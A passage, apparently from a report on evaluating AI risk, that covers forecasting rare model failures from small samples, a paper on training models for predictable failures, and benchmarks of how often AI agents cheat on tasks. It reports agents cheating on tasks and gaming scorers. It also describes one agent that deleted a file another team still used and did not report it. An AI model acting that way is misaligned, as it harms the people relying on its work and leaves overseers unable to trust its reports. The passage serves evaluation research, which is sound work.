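| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The share was 86% when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000. These results are useful for so small a sample, but the misses can be very large. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 powers of ten describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. A third of all forecasts underestimated the risk.

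The method assumes that evaluation queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries. A new kind of user breaks that assumption, and so does an attacker who learns from each refusal.

### Predictable failures and few failures

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, work out where the errors in such forecasts come from. Part of the error comes from fitting a line to a few extreme points. For nearly any realistic choice of sample sizes, this makes the forecast too high on average, which is safer than too low. Another part depends on how fast the tail thins out and can make the forecast either too high or too low.

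The most dangerous error occurs when deployment includes a rare kind of case that the evaluation missed. In the chatbot's traffic, one message in 10,000 comes from a user in distress. An evaluation of 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of including none of these, but a deployment of 100,000 would include about ten. A line fitted to ordinary messages could not predict how the chatbot responds to these messages.

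Schwarzer and Niekum examined a million real chatbot conversations using four scores, including reply length and toxicity. The shape of the tail differed sharply between scores and between sample sizes, so a developer can't rely on one extrapolation rule for every kind of failure.

Their remedy is to change the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. During fine-tuning, the software repeatedly splits a pool of tasks at random into a small evaluation set and a large stand-in for deployment. It forecasts the worst scores in the large set from the small one, and adjusts the model to reduce

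Σ wⱼ (forecastⱼ − actualⱼ)²

where j runs over the worst cases in the large set and wⱼ is the weight on each.

This loss rewards accurate forecasts, even if the model becomes riskier to match them. Because forecasts tend to be too high, training at first often closed the gap by raising the model's actual risk. The researchers then blocked every part of the update that would increase the risk on any task, and added a penalty for drifting from the original model.

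They tested the corrected version on two small problems. In one, a language model had to keep a one-token password secret, and the pool included a few prompts optimized to extract it. In the other, an agent crossed a grid with hazardous squares. Forecasts became substantially more accurate on new tasks, and the models kept their main abilities. Safety was about the same as after ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same pool.

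A model's failures can be predictable without being rare. Suppose one chatbot fails in 1% of cases, exactly as forecast, and another fails in one case in 100,000 after a forecast of one in a million. The second forecast was too low by a factor of ten, but the first chatbot fails a thousand times as often. Schwarzer and Niekum make this distinction, noting that objectives such as CVaR and group DRO are designed to shrink the tail, whereas theirs is designed to give it a regular shape. An accurate forecast helps a developer decide whether to release a model, and it could prevent a disaster if the developer acts on it.

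The method is also subject to the sampling limit. Its training pools contained dangerous prompts, so a developer would have to be able to produce some before using it. A developer who had such prompts could instead train directly against the failure, which made the models about as safe in these experiments.

### What cheating rates can show

Some unwanted behaviours are common enough to count directly. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache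 deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

Sampling noise doesn't explain a gap that wide, so it gives a company choosing an agent good reason to prefer one model to another. Smaller differences are weaker evidence because the estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. A model could also score 0.8% overall by cheating in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24.

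The rates can't be attributed to particular training objectives, because the 20 models also differ in size, data, reward signals, safety training and much else. Rates vary widely even within one company. Google's Gemini 4 models had rates from 8.0% to 19.5%, all far below that of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Changing only the instructions can change the failure rate about as much as changing the model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and checked all 1,518 runs for cheating. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with the ordinary prompt to 8.5% with the strictest warning, though four models cheated more after a warning.

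A tail-sensitive objective might not have helped anyway. An agent that cheats during training without the scorer detecting it receives a high reward, so CVaR would leave that run out, just as it leaves out a harmful reply that the reward model overrates. If agents learned to cheat this way, the remedy is a scorer that detects cheating.
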